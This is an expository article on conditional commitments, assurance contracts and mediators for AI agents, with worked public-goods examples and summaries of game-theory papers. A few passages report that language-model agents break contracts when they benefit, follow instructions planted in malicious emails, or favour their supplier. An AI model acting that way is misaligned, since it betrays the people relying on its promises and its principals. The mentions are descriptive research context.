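# Unanimity-conditioned commitments and assurance contracts among AI agents

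## The free-rider problem among AI agents

A unanimity-conditioned commitment is a binding promise to cooperate if and only if every other named member of a group does. It is similar to an assurance contract, which binds its signers only if enough of them sign by a deadline, and otherwise returns what they put in. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works roughly this way. Both address the free-rider problem, in which everyone in a group of people would gain if all helped pay for something, but each would gain a little more by letting the others pay. The same problem can arise among AI agents, which are programs that plan and act on someone's behalf, for instance by buying services, negotiating or writing software.

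The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* recounts David Hume's description of the problem from 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share because each sees that the project fails without him, but a thousand neighbours cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. According to the encyclopedia, the problem arises when what a member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than he gets back from his own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on anyone else's. A conditional promise addresses the last of these conditions by tying one member's choice to the others'.

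Free riding often involves a public good, which is something that is hard to keep people from using and that one person's use does not diminish for others. Street lighting is the usual example. People can also contribute to a public good by holding back, as when factories limit their pollution.

### Ten agents with one unit each

A small game makes the incentives exact. Ten agents each hold one unit, which they either keep or contribute. Every contributed unit pays 0.3 to each of the ten, including the agent that gave it up. So for each agent

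payoff = 1 − own contribution + 0.3 × total contributions.

Each agent ends with 3.0 if all ten contribute and keeps its initial 1.0 if none do. A lone defector ends with 3.7, and a lone contributor with 0.3.

| Other agents who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The gap is 0.7 in every row because a contributor gives up 1 and gets 0.3 of it back, whatever the other nine do. Keeping the unit is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that does best against everything the others might do. The game has just one Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing its own, and in it nobody contributes. Yet each contributed unit returns 3 in total, so the ten agents together forgo two thirds of what they could have had. This is a social dilemma,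 a situation in which each agent does better by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

People do not play this game quite as the theory predicts. Isaac, Walker and Thomas gave students these same incentives in 1984, in groups of ten with a return of 0.3 per token, and the students contributed about a third of their tokens on average over ten rounds. But across groups of four and ten combined, at that same return, the share fell from 43% in the first round to 17% in the last.

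### Fear and greed

An agent may keep its unit because it expects the others to keep theirs, in which case contributing would leave it with 0.3. It might instead expect the others to contribute, and keep its unit because it prefers the 3.7 it would get by doing so to the 3.0 it would get by contributing.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, separate these motives formally for any number of players. They compare what a player earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators rises. A game has fear if defecting pays better when few others cooperate, and greed if defecting pays better when many do. Fear here is only the name of an inequality between payoffs, so it applies to programs as well as people. The ten-agent game has both properties.

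Their definition of a social dilemma requires only one of the two, so it is broader than the definition above. It includes Stag Hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing. A player who is sure the other will cooperate has no reason to defect. It also includes Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and each would like the other to swerve. A driver is tempted to exploit an opponent who swerves, but is better off swerving if the opponent won't.

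The distinction between fear and greed matters because a remedy for one can leave the other untouched. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, tried a separate remedy for each. Seven people each had $5 to give or keep. If enough of them gave (three in some groups, five in others), everybody received $10, including those who had kept their $5. One version removed the fear by adding a money-back guarantee for contributors if too few gave. Another removed the greed by adding a "fair share" rule, so that if the project succeeded, those who had kept their money ended up with no more than the contributors.

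The guarantee did very little. With a threshold of three, 61% contributed, against 51% in the plain version; with a threshold of five, it was 65% against 64%. Under the fair-share rule, 86% and 93% contributed. Dawes and colleagues had expected something like this, because a person who thinks the guarantee will reassure everyone else also thinks the project will succeed without him, and keeps his $5. Participants' stated expectations of one another gave this explanation some support, but not enough to account for the whole result. The percentages don't carry over directly to the ten-agent game, where no single contribution can decide whether a project succeeds, but they suggest that a refund on its own is a weak remedy, at least for people.

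### A promise with a condition

Discussion does not change the payoffs. An agent that announces it will contribute still earns 0.7 more by keeping its unit. The ten agents lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others have good reason to believe because whoever made it either cannot break it or would lose by breaking it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses the two-player version of the dilemma, the Prisoner's Dilemma, to show that this problem is separate from ignorance or misunderstanding, since both players know everything about the game and still defect. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other strictly prefers to cooperate. An unconditional promise would not have this effect, because the other player could take advantage of it by defecting.

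Suppose each of the ten agents promises to cooperate only if no one defects. A defector earns 3.7 against nine agents who contribute unconditionally. Against nine who have made this promise, its defection cancels all nine contributions, so it earns 1.0 instead of the 3.0 it would have earned by cooperating. This removes the greed motive for defecting. It also removes the fear motive, because a signer whose partners defect keeps its unit and ends with 1.0 instead of 0.3. The promise works only if it binds everyone. If one agent makes it and eight others contribute unconditionally, the tenth can defect, lose only its share of one agent's contribution, and earn 3.4 instead of 3.0.

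A conditional promise works by changing the consequences of defecting, so the agents need not become any less selfish. Much other research on cooperation between machines changes the agents' preferences instead. Hughes and colleagues, for example, gave their learning agents a distaste for earning more or less than their neighbours.

### Why software is a special case

Conditional promises of this kind exist among people and governments. Dafoe and colleagues point to the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which US states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. They think a conditional promise is typically much harder to make alone than an unconditional one, probably because it ties the promiser to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

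That obstacle looks smaller for software. A programmer can write "contribute if the other nine have signed" in a line or two, and another program can read that code before signing. Two programs can also work through many such agreements far faster than two lawyers could. Dafoe and colleagues expect that machines may communicate with each other at higher bandwidth than people do and respond more closely to each other's strategies.

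Today's agents mostly run on language models, which do not always follow their instructions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) argues that instructions, policies and contract terms are text, and text cannot make an agent comply. The agent may make a mistake, follow instructions in a malicious email, or favour the company that supplies it. Courts give people a reason to keep contracts, but the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person that must answer for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be liable. The paper therefore puts enforcement outside the agent, in a program that blocks any action unless the agent supplies a proof that the action respects the contract. So far, it has developed this method for one agent under one contract, not for several agents whose promises depend on each other. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural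 Language* (2026) supports the need for outside enforcement, reporting that language-model agents break contracts when they benefit from doing so.

An agent's owner can undermine its promises. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that promises based on readable code can fail when nobody can inspect the code fully, or when somebody can modify it after the inspection, as an owner can. An owner can also copy an agent, sign the agreement with one copy and defect with another. This problem rarely arises among people, but a promise among agents that depends on "everyone" needs a reliable list of who everyone is.

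### Commitment devices for agents

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that society needs both to train agents to behave well and to build systems outside them that shape how they deal with each other. They compare this to road safety, which relies on traffic lights and speed cameras as well as driving lessons. One part of this infrastructure is the commitment device, a mechanism that can enforce a commitment. Their examples are legal contracts, assurance contracts and escrow, in which a third party or code holds money until stated conditions are met. Some devices could connect agents to arrangements that people already use, and developers could design others specially for agents.

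Chan and colleagues see two main uses. First, agents with money to spend, their own or a user's, could fund projects and companies through assurance contracts, much as people do on Kickstarter. Second, agents could promise to avoid a risky activity as long as others do too, even where the activity would benefit the agent or its user. The example is AI development, where competition probably leads companies to invest too little in safety. Future agents that build AI systems, or run the companies that build them, could commit not to exceed certain capability levels without sufficient safeguards, as long as others hold back too. In the ten-agent game, each developer's contributed unit would be the advantage it gives up.

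The proposal doesn't specify whether "others" means all the others or just enough of them. If it means all, one developer's refusal releases everyone else from the promise.

Chan and colleagues are more hopeful about software than law in the near term, because it is unclear how reliably a language model would respond to legal threats or social norms. They favor smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out a transaction when its conditions are met. One agent can write a smart contract and another can check it before relying on it. The main limitation is that many agreements depend on facts about the physical world, such as the condition of a building, and a smart contract is useless for these without a reliable digital source for those facts. This seems to be a much bigger problem for agreements about restraint than for agreements about funding. A smart contract can check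 how much money is in an account, but somebody has to find out whether a company has trained a system beyond an agreed level and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

The other limits concern the people around the agents. A user may be able to get round some commitment devices. For example, if the commitment is a change to the agent's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) that makes it take a certain action, the user can shut the agent down. An agent may also misunderstand what its user wants and commit money to a project the user does not support, in which case a binding commitment makes things worse. And agents that cooperate better with each other may harm people outside the agreement, such as those less able to use the technology. The payoffs in the ten-agent game leave such people out, since the 3.0 that each member earns does not reflect any harm to an eleventh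 party.

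## What "I cooperate only if no one defects" means exactly

Suppose each agent in the ten-agent game promises to contribute if and only if the other nine contribute. Of the 1,024 possible combinations of choices, only two are consistent with all ten promises, the one where everyone contributes and the one where nobody does. When nobody contributes, no agent's condition is met, so every agent keeps its promise by not contributing. Any mixture breaks a promise, because at least one agent contributes although its condition has failed. The agents end with 3.0 each if everyone contributes and 1.0 each if nobody does, and the wording of the promise doesn't determine which happens.

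*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) describes the same circularity in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players commit to matching the other's choice, they may both cooperate or both defect. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of choices is consistent with both commitments. In the paper's other example, two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, so each price would have to be $50 below the other.

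A usable promise must specify exactly what it depends on. If several outcomes still satisfy everyone's conditions, the agents also need a rule for choosing among them.

### What the condition refers to

Read literally, the promise depends on what the other agents do. That works if they act in turn. Tremblay and Song study public goods that people fund in stages. One or more players first announce contributions that may depend on what others give later, and the others then choose. They find that this can produce an efficient amount of the good in some circumstances. If nine of the ten agents have made such an announcement, the tenth knows that they will contribute only if it does. But if all ten wait to see what the others do, none of them will contribute.

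The promise can instead depend on what the others have signed. Kalai and colleagues call whatever acts on a player's behalf a "commitment device", and they require each device to respond to the other player's device, not to the action that device takes. Their example is a divorce with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can act without a lawyer, hire a tough lawyer who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible one who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The lawyers know each other's types before they act, so the circularity disappears. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do it, they cooperate.

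A drawback of this solution is that the flexible lawyer is aggressive even towards a spouse who turns up without a lawyer and simply cooperates. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) points out a similar problem for AI agents, which is that a device that responds only to particular other devices cannot cooperate with a different one that would have made the same decisions. Two agents could fail to cooperate because their developers had worded the same promise differently. Making the promise depend on what the other agent's program will do would avoid this, but then each program has to predict the other while the other is predicting it, and carelessly written programs may never finish.

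"Everyone" also needs a definition. If it means everyone who has signed, the free-rider problem remains: when nine agents sign and the tenth refuses, the nine contribute and end with 2.7 each, while the refuser ends with 3.7. The condition removes the gain from refusing only if the refuser is on the list, so the promise has to name all ten agents in advance and lapse if any of them does not sign. The drawback is that every agent on the list then has a veto.

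### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

US states have written a promise of this general kind into law. A presidential candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win, and nearly every state gives all its votes to the candidate who wins there. In a December 2001 article described in Ballotpedia's *National Popular Vote Interstate Compact*, constitutional law scholars Akhil Reed Amar and Vikram David Amar imagined a state that would support the winner of the national vote "if and only if" enough other states did.

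The Compact that states have since enacted avoids the circularity by referring to laws, which exist before anyone votes. Under New York's law, as posted on the New York State Senate website, the agreement takes effect when states with a majority of the electoral votes have enacted it. It governs an election only if enough states have it in effect on July 20 of that year, so each state knows months before the November election whether its promise applies.

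The threshold is a majority of electoral votes rather than unanimity. Any combination of states that reaches it is enough, so no single state has a veto. Even so, the Compact has not taken effect in the two decades since it was drafted. In November 2026, National Popular Vote (2026), the group campaigning for it, counted 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 electoral votes, 48 short of the threshold. The group sees a way to reach 270 in 2027 because Democrats had just won control of five more state governments, with a combined 61 electoral votes, but none of the five has enacted the Compact yet. Until the Compact takes effect, members appoint their electors as they did before, so joining early has not put them at a disadvantage in any election.

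The Compact shows that a conditional promise can work as legislation, with each member passing its own law. It's weaker evidence about free riding, because a state gains little by staying out. Once the members hold a majority of electoral votes, the winner of the national popular vote becomes president however the other states vote.

### Choosing the largest outcome

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (Heitzig, 2025) generalises such promises and uses the Compact as one example. In its mechanism, agents simultaneously submit conditional commitment functions, each specifying how much an agent will contribute for each combination of the others' contributions. "Contribution" means anything beyond what the agent would do without an agreement, so a contribution of zero is ordinary selfish behaviour. An agent may choose any function that never falls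 when the others contribute more, which excludes promises such as "I will do the opposite of what you do".

The mechanism then finds every feasible outcome, meaning every combination of contributions in which no agent gives more than its own function allows. If a is a combination of contributions, aᵢ is agent i's part of it, a₋ᵢ is everyone else's part and cᵢ is agent i's function, the feasible set is

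F(c) = { a : aᵢ ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ) for every agent i }.

Finally, the mechanism selects the largest feasible outcome, and each agent owes its contribution in that outcome. There is always a single largest one, because any two feasible outcomes can be combined into another feasible outcome by assigning each agent the larger of its two contributions. The combined outcome is feasible because no function falls when others contribute more, so every agent's limit is still at least as high as its assigned contribution. Combining all feasible outcomes this way gives one in which every agent contributes at least as much as in any other.

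A unanimity-conditioned commitment is a step function. The agent picks a target contribution for every member, including itself. Its function equals its own target if all the others reach theirs, and zero otherwise. In the ten-agent game, every target is one unit. When all ten agents submit this function, the feasible set contains "all contribute" and "none contribute", and the rule selects "all contribute". If one agent submits a function that is always zero, the feasible set contains only "none contribute".

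With a finite number of possible contributions, a program can find the largest outcome by starting with everyone contributing the maximum, lowering the contribution of any agent whose function does not allow that much, and repeating until nothing changes. If it started with nobody contributing and added agents whose conditions were met, it would stop at once, because no agent's condition would be met. Heitzig also considers a reversed mechanism that selects the smallest outcome in which each agent gives at least what its function states. He argues, working through the two-player case, that nobody contributes in any Nash equilibrium in step functions under this mechanism. So a promise to cooperate if everyone else does achieves little without a rule that selects the largest outcome.

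In this mechanism, each agent's commitment is conditional on what the other agents are obliged to do. If one breaks its obligation, the rest still owe their contributions, so the mechanism depends on enforcement. Heitzig suggests that a regulator could collect the functions much as a stock exchange collects bids, or that countries could write them into their own laws. Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) develop the second idea, which would spare countries from negotiating a treaty, in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*. They acknowledge that weakly binding laws might need monitoring and sanctions, and they assume full compliance in their simulations.

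### An example with three players

Heitzig illustrates the problem with identical players who can each supply any amount of a public good. Each player's payoff is

payoff = total supply − (own supply)² / 2.

An extra unit is always worth 1 to each player, but each unit costs its supplier more than the last. A player maximizing its own payoff supplies 1 unit, because any more would cost it more than it gains. If all three players do this, the total supply is 3 and each gets 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. Their combined payoff is highest when each supplies 3 units, because every unit benefits all three. The total supply is then 9, and each player gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5.

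| What the other two players do | Payoff from supplying 3 | Payoff from supplying 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply 3 each whatever happens | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Supply 3 each only if all three do, otherwise 1 each | 4.5 | 2.5 |

A defector gets 6.5 against unconditional cooperators because it benefits from their 6 units and supplies only 1. Against conditional cooperators, defecting reduces the total supply to 3, so the defector loses 2.0 instead of gaining 2.0.

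### Which agreements can last

Heitzig's Theorem 1 concerns stability against one agent changing its mind. An outcome can result from a Nash equilibrium of the mechanism if and only if every agent does at least as well in it as with no agreement. (The theorem covers equilibria in which agents do not choose their functions at random.)

An agent can always protect itself by submitting a function that is zero everywhere. It then contributes nothing extra, and whatever the others still contribute can only help it, so no equilibrium leaves an agent below its no-agreement payoff. Conversely, any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than no agreement is an equilibrium when each agent submits the step function for that outcome. An agent that offers less than its target cancels everyone else's contributions and can't get more than its no-agreement payoff. Offering more doesn't help either, because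 the others have promised nothing in return for the extra.

This allows many outcomes, including bad ones. In the three-player example, the players could all supply any equal amount between 1 and 5 units. At 4 units each, they would supply too much and get 4.0 instead of 4.5, but none of them could improve on this by changing its own function. No agreement is also an equilibrium. If the other two players submit functions that are always zero, nothing the third submits will make them contribute. Theorem 1 therefore shows that self-interested agents can sustain full cooperation, but it doesn't show that they will reach it.

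Unequal agreements can survive too. Suppose one player supplies 2 units and the other two supply 3.5 each. The total is still 9, but the payoffs are 7.0 for the first player and 2.875 for each of the others. Neither of these two can gain by leaving on their own, since their payoff would fall to 2.5. But together they can drop the first player and promise each other 2 units each. The first player then goes back to 1 unit, the total is 5, and the pair get 3.0 each.

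Theorem 2 deals with joint moves like this one. A set of choices is a strong Nash equilibrium if no group of agents can change their choices together so that every member gains. An outcome is in the core if no group could make all its members better off by choosing their contributions together, assuming that everyone outside the group contributes zero. Heitzig proves that the strong Nash equilibria of his mechanism produce exactly the outcomes in the core.

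If a group could do better by itself, its members could submit step functions for their own smaller agreement, and anything outsiders still contributed would be a bonus. The original outcome would then not be a strong equilibrium. In the other direction, suppose that all agents have submitted step functions for an outcome in the core, and that some group considers a joint change. If any member falls below its target, every agent outside the group drops to zero, and by the definition of the core the group can't make all its members better off from there. If all members still meet their targets, the outsiders contribute just what they did before. Any change that pleased the whole group would then have to consist of larger contributions from its members, which would not hurt the outsiders. But a core outcome leaves no such improvement for everyone to make. (Heitzig's appendix treats separately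 the cases where some agents gain and others are indifferent.)

Supplying 3 units each is in the core of the three-player example. A player alone can get at most 2.5 and a pair at most 6.0 between them, while all three supplying 3 units get a total of 13.5, the highest possible.

In this example, if two players make a separate agreement to supply 2 units each, the third gets 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, the same as under full cooperation. If it expects the other two to fall back on that agreement, it loses nothing by refusing to join the larger one. The threat in a unanimity-conditioned commitment therefore works only if the other two would return to 1 unit each, even though they could do better together. Binding promises solve this problem in Heitzig's game, where everyone submits one function at the same time, with no second round. It is harder to solve when agents can sign a new agreement after the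 first one fails.

Theorem 2 does not guarantee that a strong equilibrium exists, because the core can be empty. Heitzig proves that the core is not empty if each agent's payoff is a benefit minus a cost of its own, and each additional unit of supply adds at least as much to the benefit as the one before. The three-player and ten-agent games both meet this condition. The proof does not cover goods with diminishing returns, which include many real public goods, though the core may be non-empty for them too. Where agents differ, the outcome with the highest total payoff can lie outside the core, as it does in his example of three countries that cut emissions.

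### Finding an agreement

Agents still have to find one of these outcomes. Heitzig proposes that they begin with functions that are always zero and revise them one at a time. On its turn, each agent picks the outcome it likes best among those the others' current functions allow. It then offers to contribute as much as it can without ending up worse off than in that outcome. The result is in the core once every agent has done this once, in any order (Theorem 3).

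However, the first agent sees only zeros, so it ends up offering to accept any agreement that is no worse for it than having none. This lets later agents take most of the gain. Heitzig concedes that this is unrealistic, since the first agent would later see that it had offered too much. For agents that hold back part of what they could offer, he proves that outcomes almost surely settle in the core if they settle at all, but he does not prove that they settle.

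In simulations, Heitzig and colleagues trained neural networks to play a simple public goods game with step-function promises. The networks did significantly better than without negotiations but did not reach strong Nash equilibria. The team suspected that the learning algorithm, which the organisers of a competition had supplied, caused this shortfall. Their results in a more detailed climate model were inconclusive.

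### Mediators

Instead of promising how they will act, agents can also hand their decisions to a mediator, a trusted program whose rule is known in advance. Using a mediator is voluntary. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed much of the theory in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009).

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 7 while the other player loses 5. Each player can also hand its decision to a mediator. If both do, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one does, it defects for that player. Handing over the decision is then at least as good as cooperating or defecting directly, whatever the other player does.

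This mediator carries out a unanimity-conditioned commitment. Unlike an agent that has only made a promise, an agent that has handed its decision to the mediator can no longer break the commitment. Mediators can also follow more complicated rules, such as choosing at random or having a separate plan for every group of agents that might sign up, which means 1,023 plans for ten agents.

*Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* (Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues) gives an example where randomness helps. Several agents each send a job to one of two machines. Using the first machine always has a cost of slightly more than 1. Using the second has no cost unless every agent uses it, in which case the cost is 1 each. Each agent does better on the second machine whatever the others do, so they all use it and each has a cost of 1. If they all let a mediator choose for them, it sends one randomly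 chosen job to the first machine and the rest to the second. If any agent refuses, the mediator sends all the other agents' jobs to the second. With ten agents, the expected cost under the mediator is just over 0.1 each, while an agent that refuses has a cost of at least 1. A fixed promise would have to name the agent that uses the first machine, and that agent would have no reason to sign.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in any symmetric game, where all players have the same options and payoffs, some mediator that everyone chooses to use can achieve the best total outcome. This result does not extend to all games with unequal players. Davis and colleagues show that with two jobs of different sizes, even the best mediator may leave total costs about 21% above the minimum.

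A mediator can also fail by ignoring what its users want. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator only to maximise the total payoff, agents sometimes refused to use it or tried to exploit the agents that did. To address this, the researchers added the agents' incentives to the mediator's training as constraints.

### How harsh the fallback can be

The lawyers in the divorce example illustrate a broader result. Kalai and colleagues prove that for any two-player game with finitely many actions, a suitable set of commitment devices can support every achievable pair of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the other were trying to minimize its payoff. Each player may still decline to commit. Kalai and colleagues say the same technique works for larger groups if the players can coordinate their punishments.

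In Heitzig's mechanism, an agent that refuses to join gets at least what it would have had with no agreement, because the others can't promise to behave worse than usual. The devices in Kalai and colleagues' theorem allow such promises, so a refuser can end up with less. In the three-player example, the other two could respond to a refusal by supplying nothing instead of 1 unit each, which would leave the refuser with 0.5 instead of 2.5. This threat is a stronger deterrent, but it also makes much worse agreements stable.

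With so many possible equilibria, the players have to settle on the same one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They consider a match unlikely without communication and fairly likely with it, even if the communication is not binding. Talk can therefore help agents choose which binding promise to sign, although it could not change the incentives in the ten-agent game on its own.

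### Deposits, payments and retaliation

In *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt (2009) leave each player free to defect but make defection expensive. Everyone first decides whether to pay a deposit. If anyone doesn't pay, all deposits are returned and the ordinary game follows. If everyone pays, those who then contribute their share get their deposits back and the others lose theirs. An institution only has to hold the money and check who contributed, which is easier than collecting fines from free-riders afterwards.

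The deposit has to be larger than what a player gains by not contributing. In the ten-agent game this gain is 0.7, so a deposit of 0.8 would reduce a defector's payoff from 3.7 to 2.9, just below the 3.0 from contributing. An agent that refuses to pay the deposit gets 1.0. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), an earlier version of the paper, notes two weaknesses. First, if two or more players don't pay the deposit, no player can rescue the agreement alone, so an equilibrium without any contributions remains. Second, players need enough money to cover both the deposit and the contribution. If the ten agents have only one unit each, they can secure contributions of at most about 0.59 units each. The proposed remedy is to work in smaller steps and return the deposits after each one.

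A third party could instead pay the agents to cooperate. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria (2023)* describes another result by Monderer and Tennenholtz, about a third party that can promise payments but cannot communicate with the players. Such a third party can make each player's strategy in an existing Nash equilibrium dominant by promising payments only for outcomes that then never occur, so it pays nothing. But the only equilibrium of the ten-agent game is the one in which nobody contributes. To make contributing worthwhile, a third party would actually have to pay each contributor slightly more than 0.7, a little over 7 units in all, whereas a conditional promise requires no payments.

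When the same agents meet repeatedly, they can also sustain cooperation by threatening to stop if anyone defects. A defector in the ten-agent game then gains 0.7 in one round and loses 2.0 in every later round, provided the others notice and never cooperate again. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least about 26%. But the defector still keeps its 3.7 from the round it defected in, and the threat is useless in a game that the agents play only once. A unanimity-conditioned commitment works within a single round but, unlike retaliation, needs something outside the agents to enforce it.

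## Assurance contracts: a promise that lapses if too few sign

The organiser of an assurance contract announces a deadline and a target, which can be a sum of money or a number of signatures. Anyone invited can then pledge, usually by depositing money. If the pledges reach the target by the deadline, the organiser carries out the project. If they don't, the organiser returns the deposits. A unanimity-conditioned commitment is an assurance contract whose target is the signature of every agent on a list.

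The philosopher David Schmidtz uses assurance contracts to question the common argument that government is needed to get people to pay for public goods. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a review of his book *The Limits of Government*, describes his example of a fund for AIDS research. Schmidtz distinguishes free riding, which is motivated by greed, from the assurance problem, which is motivated by fear. His contract binds a signer only if the rest of the group pledges enough for the project to return more to her than she pays. This solves the assurance problem but not free riding. One of his remedies for free riding is to add a clause that cancels the project unless everyone signs.

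### Paying for a streetlight

Economists call this kind of scheme a provision point mechanism. In the basic model of *Provision of Public Goods* (Bagnoli and Lipman, 1989), a group decides whether to buy one streetlight. Each person can offer any amount of money. If the offers cover the cost, a collector buys the light and keeps any excess. Otherwise, he returns all the money. Everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else.

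Suppose the light costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two neighbours. Any two offers that add up to exactly 1, with neither above 0.6, form a Nash equilibrium. A neighbour who offered less would lose the light, and one who offered more would waste money. Both offering nothing is also an equilibrium, since neither will pay 1 for something worth 0.6. The refund makes it safe to offer money, but it gives neither neighbour a reason to do so if they expect the other to offer nothing.

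Bagnoli and Lipman exclude the bad equilibria with a stricter concept, undominated perfect equilibrium. They first discard dominated strategies, meaning choices that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Offering 0.6 or more is dominated, because a neighbour who pays that much for the light gains nothing from it. They then require each remaining choice to be a best response even if the other players occasionally make mistakes. With offers of 0.6 or more ruled out, an offer of 0.4 or less cannot buy the light, while a higher one might. Both neighbours therefore offer more than 0.4, and they buy the light in every remaining equilibrium.

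The first step is essential because without it, one neighbour could justify offering nothing by assuming that the other's most likely mistake is to pay the whole price himself.

Their Theorem 1 extends this to groups of any size. The equilibria that pass both tests produce exactly the outcomes in the core. If the light is worth more to the group than it costs, the group buys it and no member pays more than the light is worth to him.

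The theorem assumes that people know each other's valuations. If they don't, they may offer less and gamble that the others will make up the difference, although Bagnoli and Lipman argue that a small amount of uncertainty does little harm.

A single round of offers can also fail when the good comes in several sizes. Suppose two neighbours each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7, and that one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Two lights are best for the pair, but at least one neighbour must offer 1.15 or more. If he cuts that offer by 1, the pair can still pay for one light, so he saves 1 and loses only the second light, which is worth 0.7 to him. Bagnoli and Lipman solve this by collecting for additional lights in successive rounds and stopping when a round falls short, though they also need a stricter equilibrium concept. They explain that a small cut in one person's contribution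 has to cause a large drop in what the group gets.

If one unit is missing in the ten-agent game, every agent loses 0.3 and the other nine units work as well as before, so there is no such drop. An assurance contract has to create the drop by rule, and its effect depends on the threshold.

### Four signers or ten

Suppose that each agent that signs must contribute its unit if the number of signers reaches the threshold, and that agents that don't sign keep theirs. The table compares thresholds of four and ten.

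| Other agents who sign | Threshold 4: sign | Threshold 4: refuse | Threshold 10: sign | Threshold 10: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

An agent is pivotal if its choice decides whether the threshold is met. When all ten must sign, an agent is pivotal if the other nine have signed, and refusing then lowers its payoff by 2.0. Otherwise it earns 1.0 whether or not it signs. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing and sometimes better, so discarding dominated strategies, as Bagnoli and Lipman do, leaves only signing.

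With a threshold of four, an agent's signature decides whether the contract takes effect only if exactly three others sign, and the agent then gains 0.2 by signing. If four have already signed, the contract will take effect anyway, so a fifth agent faces the original dilemma again. It would earn 1.5 by signing and 2.2 by staying out. In any equilibrium where the contract takes effect for certain, exactly four agents sign. They earn 1.2 each, and the six who don't sign earn 2.2 each. The total is 18, compared with 10 if nobody contributes and 30 if everybody does. Any four of the ten agents could be the signers, so there are 210 such equilibria, and every agent would prefer one in which it doesn't sign.

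Raising the threshold by one adds 2 to the total, but even a threshold of nine leaves room for one free rider. Below four the contract is useless, because three signers would get only 0.9 each. A refund therefore removes the fear motive at any threshold of four or more, but only a threshold of ten removes the greed motive, because it makes every member of the group pivotal.

Palfrey and Rosenthal, in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, studied projects that need a certain number of fixed contributions. They found that, with or without a refund, there is an equilibrium in which exactly the required number of people contribute. Among equilibria in which no one chooses at random, a refund preserves all the existing ones and may add others. This fits the small effect of the money-back guarantee in the experiment by Dawes and colleagues.

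An organiser can also make an agent pivotal by changing who pays. In an example from Healy's *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies* (2007), two agents would do best to spend 6 in total on a public good. If each must either pay 3 or stay out, only one pays in equilibrium, because an agent whose partner pays gets 12 by paying and 13 by staying out. If the first agent must cover the whole bill, it pays, because it gets 9 by paying and 8 by refusing. This outcome is efficient but very unequal, since the second agent gets 15 without paying. Healy also proves that in some economies, every efficient division of the bill would lead at least one agent to opt out if it could.

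### A small cost of signing

The argument for a threshold of ten holds only if signing doesn't lower an agent's payoff. Suppose signing lowers it by 0.01, perhaps because checking the contract takes computation, and the contract doesn't compensate for this loss. An agent that signs when some of the others don't now ends with 0.99 instead of 1.0. Refusing is better in that case, so discarding dominated strategies no longer rules it out. "Nobody signs" becomes a strict equilibrium, meaning that any agent that signed alone would be worse off.

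"Everybody signs" is a strict equilibrium too, with a payoff of 2.99. An agent should sign if it thinks there is more than a 0.5% chance that all nine others will. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 56% likely to sign for the chance to be that high. Agents that think the others are less likely to sign than this will stay at 1.0 each, even though the cost of signing is tiny. One way to offset that cost is a refund bonus, which pays signers if the contract fails.

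### Agents that never come to the table

The Coase theorem holds that people who can bargain without cost, with clear property rights and full information, will reach an efficient agreement. Dixit and Olson (2000), in *Does voluntary participation undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that earlier work overlooked that voluntary bargaining includes the choice of whether to bargain at all. They therefore use a two-stage model in which each person first decides independently whether to take part, and those who do then agree on whatever is best for them jointly.

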